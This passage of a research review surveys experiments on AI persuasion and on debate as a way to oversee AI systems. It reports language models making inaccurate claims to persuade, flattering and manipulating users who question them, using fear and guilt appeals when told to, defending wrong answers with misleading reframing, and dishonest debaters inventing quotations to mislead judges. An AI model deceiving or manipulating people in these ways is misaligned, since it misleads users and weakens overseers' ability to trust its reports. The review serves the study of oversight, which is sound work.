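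Other changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The March 2025 GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Among the open models, using the reward model lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues used machine learning to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. These moved people by an average of 15.9 points and contained an average of 22.5 claims. Of those claims, 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation.

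The trade-off has at least one exception. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained the open models to imitate successful conversations from Study 1, accuracy rose by 4.9 percentage points and persuasion did not change significantly. All of these models are old by late-2026 standards, so the exact percentages may not apply to current ones.

### Whether the inaccurate claims did the persuading

Hackenburg and colleagues lean towards the explanation that false claims are a by-product of making many claims, and not that they persuade better than true ones. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* quotes one of them, David Rand: "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." A model asked for 30 facts about rail policy, for example, may run out of accurate ones. If this explanation is right, a model could in principle drop the false claims and lose little persuasiveness.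 But training a model to persuade will also train it to make false claims if those claims do persuade better.

Their main evidence comes from a condition in Study 2, where they told Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, to make up evidence whenever this seemed more persuasive than the truth. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, this instruction lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.5 percentage points and persuasion by 0.73 points. The interval for persuasion runs from −1.74 to 0.28, so the true effect on persuasion may be zero.

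This is a weak test, because the instruction barely changed the model's accuracy. In Study 2, models with the information prompt made about nine claims per conversation. At that rate, a drop of 2.5 percentage points in accuracy adds about one inaccurate claim every four conversations. The effect of so few would be hard to detect even if false claims were very persuasive. The tool may also have missed invented claims that were close to the truth. Still, the result suggests that permission to lie did not make this model much more persuasive than it was with a prompt that already produced many errors.

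Hackenburg and colleagues also compared all their conditions statistically and found no study in which those with more inaccurate claims persuaded better than others with the same total number of claims. In Study 3, each accurate claim was associated with a gain of 0.31 points and each inaccurate claim with 0.30 points less, so inaccurate claims seemed to add almost nothing. This comparison has the same weakness as the claim counts, because nobody randomised the number of inaccurate claims. Grok-3, for instance, made many of them and may have persuaded less well for unrelated reasons.

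Even if the by-product explanation is right, false claims may persuade about as well as true ones when readers can't tell them apart. Emotional appeals would then add little when a model argues for a poorly supported position, because it could keep producing factual claims, true or false. The experiments don't test this directly, since the researchers assigned positions regardless of how well the evidence supported them.

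### The election experiments

In a companion set of experiments published in *Nature* the same month, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. They report that the conversations changed candidate preferences by more than traditional video adverts typically do. In the US experiment, a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes, according to Bailey and Torres (2025) in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*.

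That is less than half the average effect in the UK studies. The scales and issues differ, but we might also expect such a gap if information accounts for much of the persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about, and most Americans already knew a lot about Donald Trump.

Lin and colleagues found that the models argued with relevant facts and evidence rather than sophisticated psychological techniques. A list of a model's techniques can't by itself show which ones changed people's minds, but Nature Asia (2025) reports that facts and evidence, such as discussion of policy, persuaded better than arguments about the candidates' personalities.

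In all three countries, models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published alongside the experiments, Vargiu and Nai (2025) warn that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models "know" and spread errors unevenly, even when the models are explicitly told to be truthful (quoted in Nature Asia).

Participants in these experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which voters in a real campaign might not know. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may be unwilling to spend nine minutes discussing policy with a chatbot unless they are paid. Neither limitation affects the comparison between strategies much, unless suspicious participants discount stories more heavily than statistics.

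### Talking people out of conspiracy beliefs

Conspiracy theories are a harder test of whether facts persuade. According to one influential view, these beliefs meet psychological needs and protect people's identities, so at some level believers want to believe and therefore ignore evidence against them. If so, appeals to those needs should work better than counterevidence.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, considered whether earlier corrections had failed because they were too weak and too general. They had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered each person's own reasons with evidence. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

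People in these conversations might have responded to the attention, or to the authority of a machine that seemed to know everything, rather than to the evidence. *Just the facts* varied key features of the conversations across eight groups with 1,297 participants in total, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a pre-registered experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations still reduced belief when participants perceived the AI as human. Deference to machines therefore can't be the whole explanation, although people may also defer to a person who seems well informed.

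### Talking people into them

If people respond to whatever evidence a model gives them, the same method should also be able to create conspiracy beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that it can in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They conclude that people are not inherently more resistant to misleading AI than to informative AI.

Arguing for and against conspiracy theories did not have entirely symmetrical effects. Arguing against a theory produced large changes in belief more often, and a later correction could undo the effect of arguing for one. Debunking also strongly affected the mock social media posts participants wrote afterwards, while promoting a theory had little effect on them. One advanced model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracies.

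When the researchers told the model to give only accurate information, it became much less effective at promoting conspiracies. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the by-product explanation, under which removing the false claims should make little difference. The likely reason is that the case for a false conspiracy theory is weak, so without invented or distorted evidence the model may have few arguments left. Most questions about tax or rail policy, by contrast, have real evidence on both sides, so a model limited to accurate claims still has plenty of arguments. Whether inaccuracy is a by-product or a cause of persuasion may therefore depend on how strong the case is.

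The instruction could also have worked by making the model hedge or argue less forcefully. To separate the two explanations, researchers could count the checkable claims under each instruction and see whether the number fell along with the effect. It would also be useful to know what the model used in place of those claims. In a disclosure game, a speaker who has a weak case and cannot lie has no reason to show its evidence, so a model in that position might turn to emotion.

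### Emotion against evidence in single replies

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) labels replies that challenge someone's view by whether they use logos, ethos, pathos or a combination. Replies that used only pathos, or emotional appeal, persuaded people 41.67% of the time, and replies that combined all three persuaded them 57.08% of the time. The corresponding averages for language models were 24.34% and 65.93%, so purely emotional replies persuaded models much less often than they persuaded people.

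The study labelled people's replies after the fact, so its figures do not show that adding logos and ethos to an emotional reply would raise its success rate by 15 percentage points. The writers who used all three may have had better arguments, known more about the subject or written more. Emotion-only replies may also have been more common on certain topics.

An experiment could remove these differences by randomly assigning each participant one of the four footbridge passages, which vary emotion and evidence separately. All four would be the same length and argue for closing the bridge. Comparing the two emotional passages with the two neutral ones would give the average effect of emotion, and comparing the two checkable passages with the other two would give the average effect of evidence. Researchers could also measure how much more persuasive, if at all, the girl's story is with the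 engineer's findings than "Picture your own child" is without them. If the difference were small, speakers who appeal to emotion would persuade almost as well without evidence as with it.

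## What models write in ordinary advice, when challenged and when defending a wrong answer

The persuasion experiments measured what changes people's minds, but an emotional appeal is a sign of a weak case only if models make such appeals more often when the evidence is against them. Researchers have labelled what models write in everyday advice, in arguments with sceptical users, and in defence of wrong answers. Most of these studies varied the pressure on the model, for example by telling it to persuade or by having someone object to its answer, but few varied the strength of its case. A model could make more emotional appeals under pressure whether or not it is right, so results about pressure can't show whether those appeals indicate a weak case.

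### Ordinary advice

Poungpeth and colleagues, whose labelling method was described earlier, audited conversations in which the user only wants information or advice. They took the ten most upvoted posts from each of four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations, and rewrote each post as a one-sentence question. A model played the user in one of 15 styles, such as seeking advice, venting or correcting the other speaker. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 or Qwen3 answered. Half of the 6,000 conversations also included an instruction to be persuasive. The table leaves those out and compares the rest with 372 popular human comments on the same posts.

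| | Model turns | Human replies |
|---|---|---|
| Any persuasion technique | 99.96% | 63.4% |
| Logical appeal | 68.9% | 22.6% |
| Framing | 34.3% | 4.9% |
| Encouragement | 19.6% | 10.5% |

Logical appeals were three times as common in the models' turns as in the Reddit comments. Part of the gap probably comes from the format, since more than a third of the Reddit comments contained no technique. Among replies with at least one technique, about 36% of the human ones made a logical appeal, which narrows the gap from 46 percentage points to 33. A reply could be labeled a logical appeal without containing any facts.

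Negative emotional appeals were 10.3 percentage points more common in human replies than in model replies, and only people made threats. Models were more encouraging, and positive emotional appeals were among their six most common techniques.

The pattern changed most on mental-health questions, where models encouraged the user in 53.1% of turns. If the four topics supplied equal numbers of turns, the average for the other three was about 8%. Logical appeals appeared in 76% to 82% of turns on the other topics and, on the same assumption, in about 40% of turns on mental health. Much of this encouragement is what a considerate adviser would write. A sentence such as "It makes sense that you're exhausted" may comfort the reader without supporting any claim, in which case it isn't an emotional appeal in the sense used here. But Poungpeth and colleagues warn that heavy encouragement could validate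 harmful beliefs or discourage people from seeking professional help.

The models also differed in which appeals they used. Qwen3 made positive emotional appeals 11.1 percentage points more often than the average of the five models, while Claude Sonnet 4 was 9.2 points above average for logical appeals and 8.0 points above for evidence. An overseer who applied the same threshold for emotional appeals to both would flag Qwen3 more often, even if the two were right equally often.

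### How topic can imitate a weak case

Poungpeth and colleagues did not vary how well the evidence supported the advice, so their audit provides a baseline for ordinary replies but no rate for weakly supported ones. It does show why simply comparing the two could mislead. Suppose a model makes emotional appeals in half of its replies about mental health and a tenth of its replies about marketing, however strong its case is. If good evidence is scarcer for the mental-health questions, weakly supported replies will contain emotional appeals more often, even though the weak evidence did not cause them.

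| 100 replies on each topic | Weak cases | Appeals in weak cases | Strong cases | Appeals in strong cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 60 | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| Marketing | 20 | 2 | 80 | 8 |
| Both topics | 80 | 32 (40%) | 120 | 28 (23%) |

When the two topics are combined, appeals are 1.7 times as common in weak cases as in strong ones. Within each topic, they are equally common in weak and strong cases, so someone who already knows the topic can't learn anything about a case's strength from an appeal. Researchers can keep topic from distorting the comparison by having the same model argue both sides of the same question.

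### Instructions to persuade or manipulate

In the half of the audit that instructed models to be persuasive, they relied even more on explanation. Logical appeals rose to 77.4% of turns, and framing rose by 18.4 percentage points. "Reflective thinking", or encouraging users to think the matter through, fell by 17.6 points to 3.7%. The instruction made the models more one-sided, but they did not generally turn to emotional appeals.

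In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind looked for more aggressive tactics. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, and they chose eight signs of it, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. They had Gemini 3 Pro argue for or against a public policy in conversations with people in the UK, the US and India. They instructed one version of the model to use manipulative cues. They gave another only the goal of changing the person's mind, and told it not to deceive the person or invent misinformation.

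A labelling model found at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the version given only a goal. The most common cues in both versions were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and "othering and maligning". Each conversation had at least five exchanges, so the share of people who would encounter a cue is higher than the share of replies containing one. If cues occurred independently, 37% of five-reply conversations with the version given only a goal would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower, because cues are likely to cluster in certain conversations.

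Manipulating more did not reliably make the model more persuasive. On public policy, both versions of the model changed more minds than a set of one-sided information cards did, but the two versions did not differ significantly from each other. In companion studies about investments and health supplements, the version told to manipulate did better on some measures.

In conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, people were less likely to move towards the model's position. The appeals may have put people off, or the model may have used them mostly on people who were already resisting. The study can't distinguish these explanations because Akbulut and colleagues randomised the model's instructions but not the individual cues. They also did not vary how well supported the model's position was, so the 8.8% measures the effect of giving the model a goal, but not whether that effect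 depends on the strength of its case.

Akbulut and colleagues also generated synthetic dialogues and found more manipulative cues in them than in the conversations with real people. This is a reason for some caution about the audit of everyday advice, because a model played every user in it.

### When users push back

*How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* (Walsh) describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who tried to check GPT-4's work. Their task was to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers, from MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick, logged 4,339 prompts, about 60 per person, and classified the tactics in GPT-4's responses. The abstract of *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244 consultants for what appears to be the same study. The 72 may be the ones who tried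 to check the model's answers.

When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first added statistics and other supporting information. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort and transparency, but kept its conclusion. When questioned further, it combined claims to credibility, logical arguments and attempts to build rapport. Kate Kellogg, one of the researchers, says the consultants' attempts to check the answers triggered this behaviour.

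The order is similar to the one in Kovařík and Carey's model of debate, where debaters turn to irrelevant material after they run out of useful facts. As in that model, running out of facts doesn't show that a speaker is wrong. GPT-4 could have recommended the right brand, given its best reasons, and had little to add except reassurance when the user repeated the objection.

The task also makes it hard to tell whether GPT-4 was wrong. Choosing a brand for investment may have no single correct answer, so a model that sticks to a reasonable recommendation is not necessarily defending a weak case. Walsh reports that GPT-4 sometimes pushed wrong suggestions, but does not count its tactics separately for right and wrong ones. The researchers observed how the model behaved when challenged but did not control how strong its case was.

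Longer conversations also tend to contain more kinds of tactic. If a model used a tactic in a random 10% of its replies, the chance of seeing it at least once would be 27% after three replies and 65% after ten. Rates per reply would show whether the behaviour had changed, but Walsh describes the escalation without giving them.

Some of the behaviour the researchers classified as emotional is also fairly mild. Their examples of pathos include agreeing with a consultant ("You are correct in your assessment") and using "we" to suggest a partnership. Both can build trust, but neither is close to an appeal to fear or pity.

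The everyday-advice audit found no comparable escalation. Models used nearly the same mix of techniques with users who argued or corrected them as with other users. The audit's conversations were much shorter, averaging fewer than three labelled model turns, so they may have ended before any escalation began. The models were also newer. Developers have changed how their models respond to criticism since GPT-4 was released in 2023, so GPT-4's sequence of tactics may not describe current systems.

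### Explaining a wrong answer

*LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues, 2024), an early study of weak cases, asked models to explain wrong answers. For each of 500 commonsense questions, the researchers chose the second-best answer as the wrong one. In each of 600 sentence pairs, the first sentence either implied or contradicted the second, but the model had to defend the label "neutral", which means that it does neither.

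GPT-4 Turbo then looked for ten persuasion strategies in the explanations. The table gives the range for six of these strategies across GPT-4, Claude and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Strategy | Commonsense questions | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting the answer as better than the alternatives | 79–90% | 20–37% |
| Selecting favourable evidence | 67–79% | 43–67% |
| Selecting favourable facts | 67–72% | 37–56% |
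| Reframing the question | 48–57% | 92–95% |
| Expressing excessive confidence | 38–65% | 62–78% |
| Appealing to authority | 3–5% | 0–4% |

One pair of sentences shows how reframing works. In the first, two boys in shorts and sandals throw pebbles from a dirt path into water. In the second, two boys throw pebbles into water. The first clearly implies the second, but GPT-4 defended the answer "neutral" by pointing out that the second leaves out the boys' clothes and the path. GPT-4 was judging whether the second sentence fully summarizes the first, not whether it follows from it. Its premises are true, so fact-checking them wouldn't expose the error, and a reader would have to notice that they don't support the conclusion.

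Human raters scored GPT-4's explanations for wrong answers to the commonsense questions 4.68 out of 5 on average for factual correctness. The explanations made those answers more convincing, raising their average convincingness score from 2.96 to 3.53.

None of the ten strategies is an emotional appeal. When Ajwani and colleagues repeated the labelling with Zeng's list of 40 techniques, which includes emotional appeals, a few techniques, such as logical appeal, encouragement and framing, dominated. The models mostly defended wrong answers in the style of an explanation.

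However, the models' instructions may have produced some of these strategies. In the prompt for the commonsense questions, Ajwani and colleagues told models to argue that the answer was "definitely correct", to explain why every other option was wrong, and not to acknowledge that another could be right. A model that followed these instructions would score highly for confidence and for comparison with the alternatives even if its answer were correct. The researchers expected models to use the same strategies for right answers, but didn't report how often they did. Every case in the study was weak, so the frequencies don't show which strategies distinguish a weak case from a strong one.

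### The same models on the true and false sides

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) supply much of the missing comparison in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They wrote 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two options and one correct answer. For example, one question was on which day a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day was half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, though day 5 is tempting. Participants discussed each question for up to five minutes with an adviser instructed to defend either the true or the false option. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in three experiments, and GPT-5 or another person in the fourth.

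GPT-5.5 labelled 14 features of each conversation, and it agreed with human labellers about as well as they agreed with each other. These figures are for the model advisers.

| | Defending the true answer | Defending the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Made at least one false statement | 7% | 94% |
| Made a misleading statement | 5% | 68% |
| Gave up the assigned answer | 0.07% | 8.0% |

When defending false answers, models also used less mathematics (odds ratio 0.38) and appealed less to general principles such as scientific laws (0.64). They were more likely to acknowledge the other person's view, with remarks like "I get why you'd think that, but..." (1.68). Jones and colleagues do not report a difference in flattery or personal engagement between models defending true answers and those defending false ones. Models flattered people more when the person already agreed with the assigned answer,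 whether that answer was true or false.

The features that a reader can see without checking anything were weak clues to whether the model was wrong. If a model uses mathematics in half of its conversations on the true side, an odds ratio of 0.38 means that it does so in about 28% on the false side. An overseer who began with even odds and saw no mathematics would then put the chance that the model is wrong at 59%. If the model acknowledges the user's view in 45% of conversations on the true side, it does so in 58% on the false side, and seeing an acknowledgement raises the chance from 50% to only 56%.

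A false statement is a much stronger clue. If one appears 94% of the time when the model is wrong and 7% of the time when it is right, finding one raises the chance that the model is wrong from 50% to 93%. But the user may lack the knowledge to spot it. Some of the gap may also come from the task, since a model that states a wrong answer has already made a false statement. The percentages for misleading statements are less certain than they appear, because the two human labellers agreed on them at a kappa of only 0.36.

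In the disclosure games that rule out lying, a speaker with very weak evidence stays silent. These models mostly made false statements instead. Across participants' first and final conversations, they persuaded 81% of people who had disagreed with a true answer and 71% of those who had disagreed with a false one, a fairly small drop. Models that can persuade people with false statements have less need for emotional appeals when their case is weak.

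Jones and colleagues varied the strength of the case directly, but the features they report don't include appeals to fear, pity, guilt or hope. Their experiments show that models used fewer of some kinds of checkable argument when arguing for the false side, but not whether they made more emotional appeals. Questions about sourdough and physics also give a speaker few natural opportunities to appeal to emotion. A similar experiment on medical or financial advice, with known right answers, would be a better test.

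When defending false answers in the experiments, models gave up in 11.0% of conversations with someone who initially disagreed, compared with 2.6% when the person agreed. The sourdough question accounted for almost half of these concessions, probably because a short calculation exposes the false answer. GPT-4 persisted under pressure from the consultants, but a model with a hopeless case may instead stop defending it.

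Style differed more between models than between the true and false sides. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 flattered the user in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 in 8%. GPT-5 never gave up an assigned answer in 702 conversations, and it made misleading statements in 84% of its conversations on the false side, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5. An overseer who had learned to distrust GPT-4.5's flattery would have seen much less of it from GPT-5, although GPT-5 made false statements just as often.

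### Arguing against one's own beliefs

A speaker can also argue for a position it considers weak. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested this with moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. They asked each of four models every question five times, took its most frequent answer as its belief, and repeated the test with reworded questions. They kept the 145 questions on which every model's answer stayed the same after rewording. The models then debated each other, sometimes arguing for their own answer and sometimes against it, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates.

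All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed. But when GPT-5 compared each model's arguments for and against that model's own belief, it rated the arguments against as clearer and more relevant, and found that they cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more. Carro and colleagues suggest a parallel with people, for whom lying takes mental effort and often leads to longer, more elaborate stories, but they add that this may not carry over to models.

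The judge's opinions could explain both results more simply. In debates where the two sides wrote at the same time, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same answer to a given question 84.5% of the time, whichever models were arguing. If the debaters tended to share the judge's opinions, they would win more often when arguing for their own beliefs, even without arguing any better. Debaters arguing against the judge's opinion might need clearer points and more examples to persuade it.

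This study shows that a speaker can offer more apparent evidence for a position it rejects than for one it holds, so the amount of support in an argument doesn't reliably indicate what the speaker believes. The study varied whether the speaker believed the position, not whether the position was true, because the questions had no agreed right answers. It also did not count emotional appeals.

Belief had a clearer effect on the human advisers in Jones and colleagues' experiments, because those questions had right answers. Each adviser answered the questions before receiving a side to defend. Advisers were least convincing when they defended a false answer they had already rejected, succeeding in 26% of final conversations, compared with 74% when the answer they had rejected was true. When they defended their own earlier answer, they succeeded in 43% of final conversations if it was false and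 56% if it was true.

### Human speakers and false claims

The same experiment also allows a direct comparison between people and GPT-5. This table shows how often each made at least one false statement.

| | Defending the true answer | Defending the false answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.8% | 96% | 20 |
| People | 35% | 88% | 2.5 |

People and GPT-5 behaved similarly when defending wrong answers. The large difference was in how they defended correct ones, which people often supported with invented or mistaken facts. One person claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile high. If an overseer began with even odds that an answer was wrong, finding a false statement in GPT-5's defense of it would raise that chance to 95%, compared with only 72% for a person's defense. The same habit can be much weaker evidence of a weak case in one kind of speaker than in another, so rates of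 emotional appeals in human writing can't be applied directly to models.

A much larger collection shows how easily a high rate of emotional appeals can mislead. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label the persuasion strategies in 214,646 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. The claims came from 236 organisations and were in 51 languages. GPT-4o found an emotional appeal in 64.7% of them.

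That number can't confirm the suspicion about emotion, because it covers all the claims in the collection, of which fact-checkers rated 76.3% false, 19.4% unclear and 4.3% true. The true claims are too few to affect the total much. The rate among the rest would be 67.6% if no true claims contained an emotional appeal, and 63.1% if all of them did. The overall figure is therefore a good estimate for false and unclear claims taken together, but the rate among true claims could be anything.

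To judge whether an emotional appeal is a sign that a claim is false, an overseer needs to know how often true claims contain one. Appeals would be only about 1.1 times as common in the false claims if 60% of comparable true claims contained one, but more than three times as common if 20% did. The 4.3% of claims that fact-checkers rated true would be a poor comparison group, because fact-checkers had some reason to examine them. A better group would match the false claims on subject, language and place of publication. Language and place of publication matter because emotional appeals appeared in 80% of the Arabic claims but 62% of the English ones, and claims on social media used more emotional strategies than other claims on the same topics.

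Many claims in the collection also appeared to offer evidence. Half appealed to an authority, and 23.7% falsely or misleadingly attributed information to a reputable source. Emotion and some form of authority appeared together about as often as chance would predict, so neither seemed to replace the other.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether models judge claims better when they use persuasion strategies as clues. They asked models to rate how believable 240 false claims and 40 true ones were, on a scale from 1 to 7. Some of the models first received a description of the strategies common in misinformation. For claims about which Gemini 2.5 Flash reported having no reliable facts, the description reduced the gap between its ratings of true and false claims from 0.88 points to 0.44, because it rated true claims as less believable without lowering its ratings of false ones. When the description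 came with a reminder that a persuasion strategy doesn't make a claim false, the gap grew to 1.96 points. For GPT-4o-mini, tested on all the claims, the gap grew from 0.77 points to 1.61 with the description alone and to 2.06 with the reminder added.

Among 749 people, the description and reminder together widened the gap by only 0.23 points compared with no briefing, which could easily be chance. The benefit was larger for claims on unfamiliar topics, at 0.42 points. People's belief in true claims stayed almost the same under every briefing, so they did not make Gemini's mistake. Some of the models' improvement may have come from recognizing machine-written text, because GPT-4o wrote all of the false claims, while the true ones came from news outlets and official sources.

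## Debate experiments: what judges reward and which checks help

If the judge of a debate listens when an opponent points out missing evidence, a speaker may gain little by telling a moving story instead. Overseers might then not need a rule against emotional appeals. Researchers have mostly tested this indirectly, by measuring how often judges reach the right answer when debaters are free to mix evidence and emotion.

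### Judges who could not read the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave judges hard questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. The debaters, mostly students from New York University's debate team, had read the story and each defended one answer. In every turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted the quotes, so the judge knew they were genuine. An average story had about 27,700 characters, so the two debaters together could quote at most 1.8% of it per round.

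After each round, the judge could give a verdict or continue for a small penalty. Judges were right 84% of the time in debates and 74% in consultancy, where the consultant's assigned answer was wrong half the time. Debates were about a third shorter and revealed 39% less of the story. Judges probably did better with less text because an opponent made sure they saw more of the passages that mattered. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, since the researchers added consultancy partway through the project.

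Judges made mistakes for different reasons in the two formats. In 52% of the consultancy mistakes, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. In 46% of the debate mistakes, the honest debater had missed an important argument or passage, and in 33% the judge had ended the debate before the debaters could respond to the judge's latest reasoning. Michael and colleagues expect judges to be more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy as speakers become more skilful, because honest debaters would miss less and dishonest consultants would hide more.

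Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 was the speaker. GPT-4 may not have been good enough at arguing or deceiving for an opponent to make a difference.

### What a verified quotation rules out

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did find an advantage with models as debaters, using the same kind of stories. Human judges were right 88% of the time after reading debates by GPT-4 Turbo, 76% after consultancy, and 60% when they answered without help. When GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, it was right in about 76% of debates, compared with 92.5% when it could read the story.

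Debaters put their quotations between special tags. The software searched the story for each quotation and marked it verified if it found an exact match and unverified if it did not. The judge was told to distrust unverified quotations.

The footbridge example shows how this limits a dishonest debater. Suppose both debaters have the county engineer's complete file, but the judge cannot open it. The file contains the February report of rot in 14 supports and a later record that the county replaced all 14. The honest debater argues that the bridge is now safe, and the dishonest one argues that it is not.

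1. Without verified quotations, the dishonest debater can invent a second inspection that found rot in 30 supports. The honest debater can deny it, but the judge has only one debater's word against the other's. Khan and colleagues warn that a dishonest debater in this position could simply make up an alternative story.
2. With the tool, the dishonest debater can still invent the inspection but cannot produce a verified line from it. The honest debater can point this out. Quoting takes almost no effort and both debaters have the file, so the judge has good reason to read something into the missing line. These are close to the conditions under which silence is informative in a disclosure game.
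3. The dishonest debater's best remaining option is a genuine line that misleads, such as the February finding of rot in 14 supports.
4. The honest debater can reply with a verified line from the repair record. A consultant arguing for closure would have no opponent to do this, and the judge might never learn about the repair.

A bare emotional appeal, such as "Picture your own child halfway across", contains nothing for the tool to verify. Khan and colleagues limited the length of arguments after finding that GPT-4 Turbo favoured longer ones even when they were worse. Under a strict limit, an emotional appeal also takes up space that could have been used for a quotation.

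But a verified quotation only proves that the words are in the source. They may still be false, irrelevant or a poor reason for the conclusion. If the engineer had written "I would not let my own children cross", the tool would verify that moving line even though it was out of date. The tool is also little help with claims about what a source leaves out, because there is no line to quote.

To test how much quotations contributed, Khan and colleagues ran debates with only quotations, with only arguments, and with both. Judges were most accurate with only quotations and least accurate with only arguments, and the same was true in consultancy, so the arguments evidently helped the dishonest side. Removing them also removed false claims, misleading interpretations and honest explanations, so the result doesn't show that emotion was the cause. Allowing only quotations might suit questions about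 a short story, but it would be a poor rule for deciding whether to close a bridge, since the residents' fears and priorities may be legitimate reasons that appear in no document.

Verification marks help only if judges use them. Khan and colleagues found that model judges sometimes credited unverified quotations despite their instructions, so they revised the judges' prompts to reduce this.

The debaters that won most often used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker debaters made up more quotations. This suggests that judges rewarded checkable evidence, although the stronger models may have been better in other ways too. Khan and colleagues also made the speakers more persuasive by having one model write several versions of an argument and a second model, which had not seen the story, pick the most convincing. This made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy,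 where the speaker had no opponent.

### Debates about the real world

In most disputes, no single short document contains the answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject many people feel strongly about. Two GPT-4o debaters received reference sources to cite. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about the pandemic and 34 sceptics. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it about the same (61.4% before, 60.0% after).

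Consultants often changed judges' minds. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when a consultant correctly disagreed, while judges who started with the right answer switched 51% of the time when a consultant wrongly disagreed. But more judges had started out right than wrong, so consultants who disagreed with the judge turned about 62 wrong answers right and about 71 right answers wrong.

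Judges with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Sceptical judges also finished 4.7 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but that difference could be due to chance.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), judges had even less to check. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. It had no sources to cite, and the judge had no verified quotations. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Of the 507 people in the study's five conditions, 92 judged the main version of debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change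 that could easily be due to chance.

The judges' final accuracy of 57.6% is not much better than chance. They also started below 50%, so their accuracy would have risen even if the debates had only confused them into guessing at random. The answers they changed are better evidence of the debates' effect.

| | Wrong at first, then switched to right | Right at first, then switched to wrong |
|---|---|---|
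| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

People who were only guessing would have switched at similar rates in both directions, as people did in consultancy. In debate, people mostly switched when they had been wrong, which is reasonable evidence that an opponent helps people without verified quotations. However, the two groups' final accuracies differ by only nine percentage points, which could be chance with so few people.

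Consultancy also raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate. After debate, confidence was a better guide to whether a verdict was right. In Carro and colleagues' pooled data from people who had read a debate, 61% of all verdicts were right, while 74% were right among those given with confidence of at least 75. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, discarding verdicts below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. An overseer could therefore act on the confident verdicts and send the rest for further checking.

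The study can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of rhetoric, because every debater was instructed to "use both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric". Judges may have improved because of the reasoning and in spite of the rhetoric, or the rhetoric may have helped them pay attention. Researchers could test this by telling some debaters to use only logical reasoning and others to use only persuasive rhetoric, on both the true and the false side.

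Carro and colleagues also had models judge the same kind of debate. The table shows the results for judges with no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

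Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a very small model, were statistically significant. Most of these judges had probably learned the relevant facts in training, so debate gave them little new information but could still lead them to abandon a correct answer. Khan and colleagues' model judges could not have learned the stories' answers beforehand, which may be why they gained so much more.

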